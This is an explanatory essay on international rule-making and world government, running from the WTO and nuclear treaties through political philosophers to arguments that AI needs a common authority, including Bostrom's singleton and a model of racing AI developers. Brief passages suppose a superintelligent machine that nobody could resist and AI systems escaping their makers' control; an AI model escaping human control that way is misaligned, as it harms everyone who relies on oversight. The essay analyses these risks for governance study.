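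Appointments to the Appellate Body needed the consent of every WTO member. American governments of both parties complained that the judges were creating obligations nobody had agreed to, and from 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment. In December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needed to hear a case. A losing government can now file an appeal that nobody can decide, which leaves the ruling without legal force. India, Indonesia and the United States have done so. The EU, China, Japan and others have set up a substitute among themselves, but the United States has stayed out.

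The WTO could bind a member against its will in a dispute, but it needed every member's consent to appoint judges to its appeals court. This meant one dissatisfied member could disable appeals for all the others. Whether the judges had overstepped their authority is a matter of opinion, and several governments shared some of the American complaints.

### North Korea's way out

The International Atomic Energy Agency began with voluntary inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and requires all other members to accept the agency's checks on their nuclear material. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

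North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. They soon found that it had made more plutonium than it declared. When the agency demanded access to two more sites, the government gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. A deal with the United States froze its reactors for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it owed only one more day's notice, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

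Verification worked in North Korea's case, since inspectors caught its false declaration a decade before it withdrew from the treaty. The Security Council then used its supranational power to impose sanctions. North Korea still kept its weapons, because it valued them more than the trade it lost and because China did not want the sanctions to bring down the North Korean government.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better overall. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and more than sixty years later nine do. Downs would ask how many of the others ever wanted them, and many probably did not. American protection also gave Germany, Japan and South Korea a reason to do without. But the treaty's inspections let each country see that its neighbour was not building a bomb, which removes one motive for building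 its own.

### What made the rules hold

The rules that lasted made breaches easy to notice and took away something the offender valued, usually access to a market. They also gave most members a reason to stay. The biological weapons treaty had no means of detecting breaches. North Korea's breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was detected, but the other members had no penalty that they were willing to use and that mattered enough to its government.

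Binding rules could hold without supranational authority. The WTO worked for more than twenty years by authorising members to punish each other, and the Montreal Protocol hardly needed its majority rule. Supranational authority was also not enough by itself, as the sanctions on North Korea showed. In Europe it helped a good deal, because it let companies enforce the law in national courts and let a majority change the rules without a new treaty each time. Europe's members accepted it gradually, in return for a market they wanted, and kept the right to leave.

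There is little evidence from the hardest cases, where a rule would deny a great power something it considers vital to its security. The biological weapons ban was such a rule for the Soviet Union, which secretly broke it. The EU avoids the problem by leaving its members in control of their armies, and the NPT by exempting the five countries that already had nuclear weapons.

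## The dispute over global democracy and world government, 1990–2026

Past treaties show what states will tolerate, but not whether a world authority could have a right to rule. Scholars largely dropped that question after the world federalist movement collapsed, and returned to it when the Cold War ended and bodies such as the World Trade Organization began to affect national law deeply. By 2008, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, universities in North America and Europe routinely advertised posts in "global governance", a term few people would have known ten years earlier.

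### Kant's league and Rawls's warning

Both sides of the dispute cite the German philosopher Immanuel Kant in their support. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he compared states to people living without law. Such people threaten one another even when nobody is fighting, so each may force his neighbour to join him under a common law or move away. Kant thought nobody could force states in the same way, because each already has its own legal order. He proposed a league of free states that would keep the peace but have no power to coerce its members. It would grow around a strong republic, since citizens who must fight and pay for a war are slower to start one than a king who risks nothing.

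Kant wrote that reason points to a world republic, but states refuse to have one, so a league must serve as a substitute that could fail at any time. He also warned against a single power that absorbed all the others. He argued that laws grow weaker as a government's territory grows, and that such a power would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. He preferred a peace based on lively competition between states.

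The American philosopher John Rawls relied on this warning in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Following Kant, he wrote that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as its regions fought for their freedom. Rawls added almost no argument of his own. He then set out principles that separate peoples could agree on. These principles leave room for cooperative bodies such as the United Nations.

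Kant was warning about one state absorbing the rest, which he expected rulers to attempt by force or trickery. A federation that states join by agreement and that has only a few powers might not end the same way. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 1995 that Kant's own principles should have led him to a federation with power to coerce, because a league whose members have no legal duty to stay cannot make peace permanent. Some Kant scholars now read the league as a first step towards such a federation.

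The claim about size has also become less plausible. India has more people than the whole world had in 1795, its constitution lists 22 languages, and it has had elected governments for nearly all of its independent history. But the railways, telephones and computers that let a government run a country this large would also help a despot run a larger one. There is therefore less reason to fear anarchy than there was in Kant's day, but at least as much reason to fear despotism.

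### Dahl on control at a distance

Robert Dahl, an American democratic theorist, argued in a 1999 essay that international organisations cannot be democratic. By democracy he meant that the people have real control over what their government decides. Even in old democracies, voters have little control over foreign policy, because few of them follow it and leaders settle most of it among themselves. Voters have even less control over international bodies, whose officials answer to governments, which answer to parliaments, which answer to voters who chose them mostly for other reasons. Dahl thought it more honest to call these bodies systems of bargaining between officials. To be democratic, they would need parties, news media and public debate on the same scale as their powers, and a sense of common identity strong enough for losers to accept defeat.

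The size of the world's population makes democratic representation harder. A member of the US House of Representatives represents about 760,000 people, while each member of a 700-seat world parliament would represent nearly 12 million.

Dahl's critics reply that national governments also fail his test. Voters control a central bank or a medicines regulator only through a similar chain of ministers and officials. Direct elections across borders are also possible, as the European Parliament shows, though only about half the voters turned out in 2024 and the campaigns were largely about national politics. Dahl accepted part of this criticism. He did not want countries to leave every international body, but he thought supporters of a new one should acknowledge the loss of popular control as a drawback and say what they expect to gain in return.

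How much control people would lose to a world regulator depends on how much they have now. An American voter, who has some influence over American AI policy, would have less over the regulator. A Kenyan voter has no influence over American policy and might gain a little through the regulator.

### Giving a say to everyone affected

The Kenyan's case rests on a principle that Dahl himself stated in 1970: everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom to include, but much less useful than it looks. Kant had started from a similar postulate: "All men who can affect each other must stand under some civil constitution." In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), the British theorist David Held used the principle to argue for assemblies at local, national, regional and global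 level, each dealing with problems of that scale.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, because nobody can list those people until the decision is made, and a decision to do nothing affects people too. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded from this in 2007 that the principle, taken strictly, gives nearly everyone on earth a vote on nearly everything. Many philosophers therefore prefer a narrower rule, under which only people who must obey a law have a claim to help make it, so someone in Kenya would have no claim to a say in American AI law.

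Supporters of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it can answer that a say need not be an equal vote. People only slightly affected might be entitled to a warning, a hearing or compensation, and only those with a great deal at stake to a vote. This makes the principle workable but a poor argument for a world government, because two countries can promise each other warnings and hearings by treaty. The argument is stronger for dangers that might kill people everywhere, because everyone is clearly affected. But nuclear weapons have posed such a danger for decades, and no nuclear state has given foreigners a vote on using them.

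### Nagel on justice and coercion

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks a world body that acquired power to bind people would owe them far more than most of its supporters expect. In *The Problem of global justice*, Nagel (2005) separates humanitarian duties, such as relieving extreme suffering and respecting basic rights, from social and economic justice, which concerns how wealth and opportunities are shared. He argues that humanitarian duties hold between all human beings, but that social and economic justice arises only among people who live under the same sovereign power, because that power forces its laws on them and also claims to act in their name. Since they are its subjects and, at least in theory, its joint authors, they can demand a justification for the inequalities it produces. A Brazilian can demand this of Brazil but not of Japan, which neither imposes its laws on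 her nor claims to act in her name.

On this view, a world state would have to consider whether its rules leave the poor with a fair share, but a treaty body that only carries out bargains between governments would not. Nagel concludes that power usually comes before justice. Most states began as unjust concentrations of force, and their subjects later struggled to make them legitimate. He expects global justice, if it ever comes, to follow the same path, beginning with effective global institutions that serve the interests of the strong.

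Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, treats the opposite, cosmopolitan view as the default in philosophy, since it follows naturally from almost every major theory of justice. People don't choose to be born into a poor country any more than into a poor family, and it is hard to see why only the second kind of bad luck should matter to justice. Nagel answers that the state makes the difference by enlisting its citizens' will, which is plausible for voters but much less so for people under a dictatorship.

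Other critics accept his link between authority and justice but deny that authority stops at national borders. *Justice, authority, and the world order* argues that the World Trade Organization (WTO) already has the kind of authority needed for questions of justice to apply to it. Cohen (2006), writing with Charles Sabel, finds that the duties arising in bodies such as the WTO and the International Labour Organization go beyond humanitarian relief but do not require the full equality that citizens owe one another.

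This middle position seems right for existing bodies. A state can leave the trade organisation, but few could do so without serious harm, so it is a stretch to say that members freely agree to its rules. The drafters of a binding charter could not treat fairness as a separate subject, because a body able to stop one country's industry while another's carried on would be deciding which countries get rich.

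### Rodrik's trilemma

The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik gave another reason for caution in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011). He argued that the world cannot have very deep economic integration, national self-government and democracy at the same time.

Deep integration requires countries to have much the same rules, because every difference in law or regulation hinders trade. If each national government adopts the rules that markets demand, its voters lose the power to choose others. Argentina tried this in the 1990s by fixing its currency to the dollar and keeping to policies that foreign lenders approved of, until riots brought down the government in December 2001. If voters are to make common rules, they need democratic institutions at the global level, and national governments become something like American states. If countries want to keep both democracy and self-government, they have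 to accept less integration, as they did under the looser trade rules of the 1950s and 1960s. Rodrik prefers this last choice because he thinks countries want things too different for global democracy to work.

Economists have objected that the goals in Rodrik's trilemma are matters of degree. A country can have substantial trade and democracy and keep most of its independence, as Denmark does. The trilemma also assumes that countries can choose less integration. A country that dislikes the rules of world trade can impose a tariff and become somewhat poorer, but it cannot keep out climate change or an epidemic that began in a laboratory abroad. Rodrik's argument is therefore good advice about trade, but it gives much less reason to reject common rules on dangers that cross borders whatever governments do.

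### Nowhere to flee and no rival

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that a single sovereign force over the whole earth, unchecked by any other, would be a nightmare of tyranny and the end of politics.

People can escape a bad government by leaving the country. Around three million had left East Germany by the time it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In the American federation, people who had escaped slavery were in danger even in Massachusetts after Congress passed a harsher Fugitive Slave Act in 1850, and thousands went on to Canada, where American law did not apply. Under a world state with a similar law, they would have had no other country to flee to. Such a state might also be harder to overthrow, particularly if it used AI to watch its subjects.

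Separate governments can also correct one another's mistakes. West Germany allowed the sale of the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and dozens of countries followed. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve it without more evidence. The drug caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children, very few of them in the United States. A single world regulator that made the same decision as West Germany would have exposed every country to the drug, leaving none for comparison.

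Defenders of world authority have a fair answer to the objection that people could not escape a world government: most people cannot escape their own governments now, because rich countries turn away the great majority of those who would like to come. A federation might even open its internal borders, as the European Union has, but that would not help someone whom the central government was persecuting. The best protection would be to give the central government so few powers that it could hardly persecute anyone, though this would work only as long as those limits held.

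Competition between regulators is worth having when mistakes stay local and someone survives to learn from them. Thalidomide harmed people where doctors prescribed it, so a careful country could protect itself. But an engineered virus would spread from the most careless country to all the others, and their better rules would come too late.

### Wendt's road to a world state

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt thinks the debate over whether to have a world state will not matter in the long run, because the process he describes ends in a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guessed in the January 2003 draft that this would happen within 100 years, and changed the estimate to between 100 and 200 years in the published version.

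Wendt takes the first of his two driving forces, the growing destructiveness of weapons, from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Any state that fears its neighbours has a reason to improve its weapons. In Deudney's image, states used to be like billiard balls and are now more like eggs. This force is not enough to produce a world state, since two nuclear powers may prefer indefinite deterrence, as in the Cold War. Wendt therefore adds a second force, the wish of people and groups to be recognised as subjects with rights, whom nobody may kill or ignore at will. Those who do not get this recognition will keep fighting for it.

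The process has five stages. In the first, states see one another as enemies with no rights. Either one conquers the rest and faces endless revolts, or equals wear each other out and agree to recognise each other. In the second, they respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. These wars become more destructive as weapons improve, and citizens grow less willing to die in them. In the third, states give up war but have not promised to help a victim if some government turns criminal. In the fourth, they defend one another, but each can still withdraw its help. In the fifth, a common authority can require that help.

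Wendt describes a loose world state in which countries could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics. They could even keep their armies, as long as there was a procedure for commanding a collective response to aggression. The world state would not need a single ruler. He says a completed European Union, extended to the whole globe, would qualify.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that Wendt's theory that a world state is inevitable leaves no room for human choice. Wendt had made his name by arguing that the relations between states are what states make of them, and on that view a world state is possible but not inevitable. Wendt had already answered that people can affect how and how quickly a world state forms, but not whether it forms.

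Another difficulty is that almost no event could count against the theory. If the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, Wendt says, the conquered would have broken away or won recognition, and the process would have resumed. He points to the fall in the number of independent political communities, from hundreds of thousands some 3,000 years ago to about 200. The number of states has risen since 1945, but he attributes this to decolonisation and treats it as temporary. He also compares the process to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. A nuclear war could permanently stop the process he describes. The theory is better read as a useful list of reasons why each halfway arrangement is unstable. It does not address whether the result would be good, and Wendt calls his claim an explanation, not a recommendation.

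### Deudney's union of restraints

Deudney drew a different conclusion from nuclear weapons in *Bounding Power* (2007), which extended his account of the early American union, with its attempt to avoid both anarchy and despotism, into a general theory. The theory holds that a shared political arrangement must be large enough to cover the distance over which people can easily destroy one another. Nuclear missiles made that distance global, so separate states can no longer protect their citizens, but a world state would put the weapons under one authority and risk despotism.

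Deudney's remedy was the same kind of mutual restraint, applied to nuclear powers with no world state above them. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, and each posted inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. Deudney wanted to extend such restraints until no government could launch a nuclear attack quickly or alone. He also pointed out that the bomb had already made democracies partly despotic, because it let one person start a war before any legislature could debate it.

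It is unclear who acts when a member stops restraining itself. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and nobody could make either country return. Deudney argues that a guardian strong enough to prevent this would itself be dangerous, so the parties should aim for restraints that are slow to undo and hard to undo in secret, giving the others time to respond. The American atomic planners of 1946 hoped to get the same protection by spreading plants among the nations. This may be enough where rebuilding an arsenal takes years, but it would be much less adequate where a party could resume the forbidden activity in a week.

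### A standard that asks for less than democracy

If global democracy is out of reach and a world state is dangerous, perhaps international bodies need to meet a more modest standard of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) try to supply one in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They argue that people who accept an institution as legitimate have a reason to comply even with rules they would not have chosen.

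Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, reject the usual tests of an international institution's legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own people and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrants a veto. The consent of democratic states is worth more, but a small democracy can hardly refuse to join the World Trade Organization, and a democracy's voters may not care about foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane also reject global democracy as a test, because it does not exist and a version built from today's states would include many undemocratic ones.

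Their own standard first requires the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, though an institution can still meet it if a few refuse. They suggest members might reaffirm the founding treaty from time to time. The institution must also not persist in violating the most basic human rights, must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and must broadly do what it says it does. Their example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to pay for food and other supplies. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN's overseers did not follow their own procedures.

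Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane require it to explain its decisions publicly and give journalists, campaigners and legislatures the information they need to check them. It must also let these groups challenge its goals and whom it answers to. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. If an institution keeps withholding information, people may presume the worst, just as a buyer may distrust a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the car.

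### Testing an imagined AI regulator

A hypothetical agency could have treaty powers to license the training of the largest AI models, inspect data centres and order a company to stop. If Japan, India, Brazil, the United States and most of Europe joined, and each parliament had to renew its country's membership every ten years, the agency would meet the first condition. China's consent would add nothing to the agency's legitimacy by this standard, since China is not a democracy. But without China the agency could not stop a large share of the dangerous work, and might do no better than the members' own regulators working together.

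The condition about rights is harder to meet than it looks, because the data centre records that inspectors would see could show who had used a model and for what. The agency would fail this condition if it kept passing such records to governments that hunt dissidents. It would also fail to do what it says it does if it let a powerful member's companies train models that it refused to let others train. Buchanan and Keohane cite evidence that the International Monetary Fund did something similar in the 1990s, when it relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich patrons.

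Making information public would be the hardest part, because a report explaining how a model helps to make a virus would also help people make one, and companies would want to keep their methods secret. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness if there are strong reasons. The agency could publish its licensing decisions and the reasons for them, and show the dangerous details only to vetted researchers chosen independently of it. It would also struggle to prove its benefit, because it is hard to show that a disaster would have happened without a regulator.

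A more basic doubt is that this standard was designed for institutions that generally do not use coercion and whose major actions need the consent of states. An agency that could shut down a national industry over that nation's objection would be more powerful than nearly all of them. Some critics find the standard too weak even for the World Trade Organization, because nobody votes and the campaigners who do the checking come mostly from rich countries. They would have a better case against such an agency. Meeting the standard would show that the agency deserved some support, but probably not that it had the right to overrule an elected government on something vital.

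### Votes for China and Tuvalu

Any institution that can outvote its members must decide how many votes each one gets. In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed giving each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population, which falls between equal votes for every state and votes in proportion to population.

His reasoning starts from the chance that one voter decides a close result at home. If everyone votes independently, as if by tossing a coin, that chance shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, according to the formula

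*chance of deciding the result ≈ √(2 / πn)*

where *n* is the number of voters. For Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, it comes to roughly 1 in 125, if everyone votes. For China it is roughly 1 in 47,000, which is about 375 times smaller. If China's delegate has 375 times as many votes as Tuvalu's, a Chinese and a Tuvaluan voter have about the same influence on the final decision.

| | China | United States | Singapore | Tuvalu | Share of all votes held by China and the US |
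|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.41 billion | 340 million | 5.9 million | 10,000 | |
| One state, one vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Seats by population | 141,000 | 34,000 | 590 | 1 | 21% |
| Seats by square root of population | 375 | 184 | 24 | 1 | About 7% |

China, India and the United States would all reject equal votes for states. Under that system, the smallest 97 of the UN's 193 members, with less than 5% of the world's people, could outvote the other 96.

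Singapore and Tuvalu would object to allocating seats by population. In an assembly of 1,000 members, China would have about 172 seats and the United States 41, while Singapore might not get one. Tuvalu would be sure of a seat only if the assembly had more than 800,000 members. Americans would also object, because China and India together would have over a third of the votes.

Nearly every government has a reason to dislike square-root voting, even though it looks like a fair compromise. China has four times as many people as the United States but would get only twice the votes. Tuvalu would fall from one vote in 193 to about one in 8,000. The United States would get roughly 2% of the votes, instead of the 4% it would have if seats were allocated by population, because the rule favours the many small and medium-sized countries over the largest ones. When Poland proposed square-root voting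 for the European Union in 2007, some Polish politicians promised "the square root or death", but Germany stood to lose from the change and Poland gave way.

Penrose's reasoning also depends on people voting freely and independently. Real voters' choices are correlated, so small electorates give their members less of an advantage than the formula implies. Chinese citizens have no free national vote, and their government would cast all 375 of the country's votes.

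A rule can require two majorities, one of states and one of population, as the European Union does. This protects both small and large countries but also gives both more ways to block a decision. None of the three rules would give the United States and China nearly enough votes to defend themselves, so they would presumably demand a veto like the one they hold in the Security Council.

### A constitution without a government

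In October 2026 the Italian jurist Luigi Ferrajoli proposed a way around some of these difficulties in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria. He wants to turn the United Nations into a Federation of the Earth with a constitution of a hundred articles, a model he calls *federalismo garantista* (a federalism of guarantees). It would have no world government. National governments would keep making political decisions, and the common institutions would exist to guarantee peace, basic rights and the protection of nature. The article does not mention AI.

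The constitution would ban the making, sale and possession of all weapons, including ordinary firearms, and dissolve national armies. Only the police and a global security committee could use force. It would also forbid the use of fossil fuels and private ownership of vital natural goods. Global institutions would provide health care, education and subsistence, and a progressive world tax would pay for them. A constitutional court would have compulsory jurisdiction, and people could move to any country. States of any kind, including dictatorships, could join and accept only some parts of the constitution, but the ban on weapons would bind them all.

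Ferrajoli's plan includes a tax, a court and a worldwide monopoly of force, so it is hard to accept his claim that it creates no new powers and only limits existing ones. The plan would be a federation in the sense used here, and a world state by Wendt's definition, which does not require a central government either.

A federal world government would be less open to some objections. Kant's fear that one state would absorb the others applies less, because elected governments would keep most of their current functions. The dispute over votes also matters less if the main rules are in a constitution that no majority can change at will. Open borders would also make it easier than it is today for people to leave a badly governed country.

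Dahl's objection applies here too. A right to health care does not determine how much to spend on hospitals in Chad, or what tax to charge in Canada to pay for it. National parliaments settle such questions by arguing and voting. Under the federation, judges and officials would settle them for the world, and voters would have even less control than in an elected world parliament. Somebody would still have to choose those judges, and the World Trade Organization's appeals system broke down over appointing its judges. Nagel's demand for justice would apply in full, since the federation would tax people and claim to act for all of them. Anyone the security committee persecuted would still have nowhere to go.

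Ferrajoli's plan also does not answer Niebuhr, who said in 1949 that constitutions work only among people who already trust one another. Ferrajoli expects trust to follow disarmament, so governments would have to give up every weapon before they trusted one another. In 1946, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on who should give up even one kind first. Ferrajoli calls the prospect highly improbable because the world is moving the opposite way, but he insists that it is possible and the only realistic alternative to catastrophe.

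## Why AI was thought to need a common authority, 2006–2026

Most philosophers and jurists who argued over world government were concerned with war, trade or poverty. The argument that AI in particular needs a common authority began largely elsewhere, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024. He and his colleagues asked what political order could survive technologies more dangerous than the atomic bomb.

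### A single agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, a short note published in a journal in 2006, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code could count, if enough people followed it and penalized those who didn't.

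Bostrom grouped such different things together because all of them could solve global coordination problems. A singleton could stop arms races and prevent one state or company from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

He also saw the danger, writing that "all the eggs are in one basket." The subjects of a bad singleton would have no other state to flee to or copy, and such a regime might use surveillance to stay in power forever.

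Bostrom's concept of a singleton is of limited use to supporters of an AI charter. He defines a singleton partly by its power to overcome all resistance, so its ability to end an arms race follows largely from the definition and does not show which institution to build. A charter that let inspectors into data centres but left the United States and China with their armies would not create a singleton.

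### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were grey because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and somebody would have used such a bomb. The American atomic planners of 1946 had relied on the same luck when they based their scheme on controlling uranium.

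Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group from doing what nearly everyone condemns. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Many people and governments pursue their own advantage, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

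Besides a weapon that anyone can build, a black ball could be a weapon that gives whichever great power strikes first a safe victory, so that two frightened governments both have a reason to attack. It could also be a profitable activity that does a little harm each time but ruins the planet when billions of people take part, like a much worse version of global warming. Or it could be an accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the materials.

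Bostrom mentions AI mostly in passing, but one of his notes describes a race to build superintelligence. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take more risk. Each developer therefore has a sensible reason to act in ways that make a disaster more likely, even though none of them wants one.

He considers four ways to reduce the danger. Stopping all technological progress would be a catastrophe, though slowing particular dangerous lines of work could help. Changing people's motives would do little against a weapon that anyone could use. He guesses that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut that risk by only 5% or 10%, because one or a few people might be enough to cause it. The remaining options are far more effective policing within states and far stronger governance between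 them.

For policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software watches for signs of an attack. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Policing alone would not be enough, because a government might refuse to watch its citizens or might itself be the attacker. Bostrom therefore also wants a capacity to settle the most serious conflicts between states, even when they have strong reasons to refuse or cheat. He argues that it should exist in advance, because treaties can take decades to negotiate and a dangerous discovery may give only days or hours of warning.

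This case for global governance is narrower than a case for world government. Bostrom says the capacity for global governance need not extend to other subjects or even be fully legitimate. Under his hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough. Campaigners for a charter who rely on his argument therefore need another reason to prefer common institutions to American or Chinese dominance, such as fairness or the likelihood of a war over who dominates.

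Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be sure the hypothesis is false. He expressly leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance and global governance, and warns that a surveillance system built for emergencies could become "turnkey totalitarianism". The economist Robin Hanson, responding to an early version in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. Their disagreement is hard to resolve with evidence, because the absence so far of a technology that destroys civilization by default is weak evidence about what remains to be invented. A global authority would bring its own dangers from the start, whether or not such a technology is possible.

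### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models the danger of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

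A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

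*s = μ / (e × n)*

where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Cutting precautions slightly gives a team a slightly better chance of winning. The cost is extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, and with more teams those cases are rarer. A team in a crowded race therefore has less reason to be careful.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

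| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when taking risks will help them win. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by dropping precautions. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes precautions equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so a team that is narrowly ahead takes almost none.

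Both patterns have exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team is then unlikely to win by gambling. With the importance of skill (*μ*) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Letting every team know all the teams' capabilities can also be safer than letting each know only its own, if skill and enmity both matter little. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% when teams know each other's capabilities and 78% when they don't.

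An arms-control inspection that reveals who is ahead could make a close race worse. But the model leaves out any way to check other teams' precautions or hold them to their promises, which an agreement would be meant to provide. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and mention agreements that would keep teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, none of which requires a body in which a state can be outvoted.

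The model is also deliberately simple. It has one winner and no second chance, and more safety always means less speed. Real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from accidents short of disaster, such as the agent break-ins of 2026. The model's most useful result is that even teams that would gain nothing from a disaster may run a high risk of one. How high depends on how much they hate to lose and how much they can gain by skimping on safety, and the model doesn't estimate either.

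### When racing pays and when it backfires

A simpler game between two states shows why those numbers matter to the debate over a charter. Each state can hold back on dangerous AI or race ahead. The payoffs below are invented, and each is what one state gets for itself.

| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 0 |
| Race, if a lone racer wins a great advantage | 10 | 3 |
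| Race, if a lone racer's uncontrolled system harms its maker | 5 | 3 |

Suppose first that if its rival holds back, a state gets 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back won't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise whatever the other did.

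A penalty can change the result. Against a rival that holds back, a lone racer gains 2, so racing stops paying once

*chance of detection × penalty > 2*

If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty has to be above 4. If they catch a tenth, it has to be above 20, which is twice the difference between winning the race alone and losing it. A weakly monitored treaty would therefore need a punishment worse than losing the race. Downs and his colleagues applied this condition to treaties in general, and it explains why so many proposals for AI start with ways to monitor chips.

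If the expected penalty is between 2 and 3, each state will keep the agreement only if it expects the other to do the same, so fear of cheating could lead both to abandon it. A state gains 3 by racing when its rival races, so the expected penalty must exceed 3 to make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. That requires a penalty above 6 if the chance of detection is 50%, and above 30 if it is 10%.

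States can impose the penalty themselves, without an authority. If the contest goes on for years, each state can threaten to resume racing for good as soon as it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats then gets 10 once and 3 in every later year, instead of 8 every year. If each state can see what the other did last year, this threat deters cheating when the chance that the contest continues for another year is above two in seven, or about 29%. The threat fails if a state that races alone wins so completely that no later rounds matter. So it matters a great deal whether advanced AI would give its first owner a lasting advantage or only a temporary one.

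Now suppose a lone racer gets only 5, because its system escapes its control and does damage at home. A state whose rival holds back then has no reason to cheat, since it gets 8 by holding back too. If the rival races, the state gets 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. Each state therefore wants to do what the other does, and will hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Inspection alone can supply that confidence, and a court with the power to punish would add little.

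The two situations may differ only in how likely a racer is to lose control of its system. If a racer gets 10 when it keeps control and nothing when it doesn't, racing alone is worth less than 8 once the chance of losing control passes 20%, and only 5 when the chance is 50%. Governments could easily disagree about whether the chance is above 20%. If one government believes it is 10% and the other believes it is 50%, the first races, and the second, knowing this, has to race too. In that case a scientific assessment that both trusted might achieve more than a binding rule.

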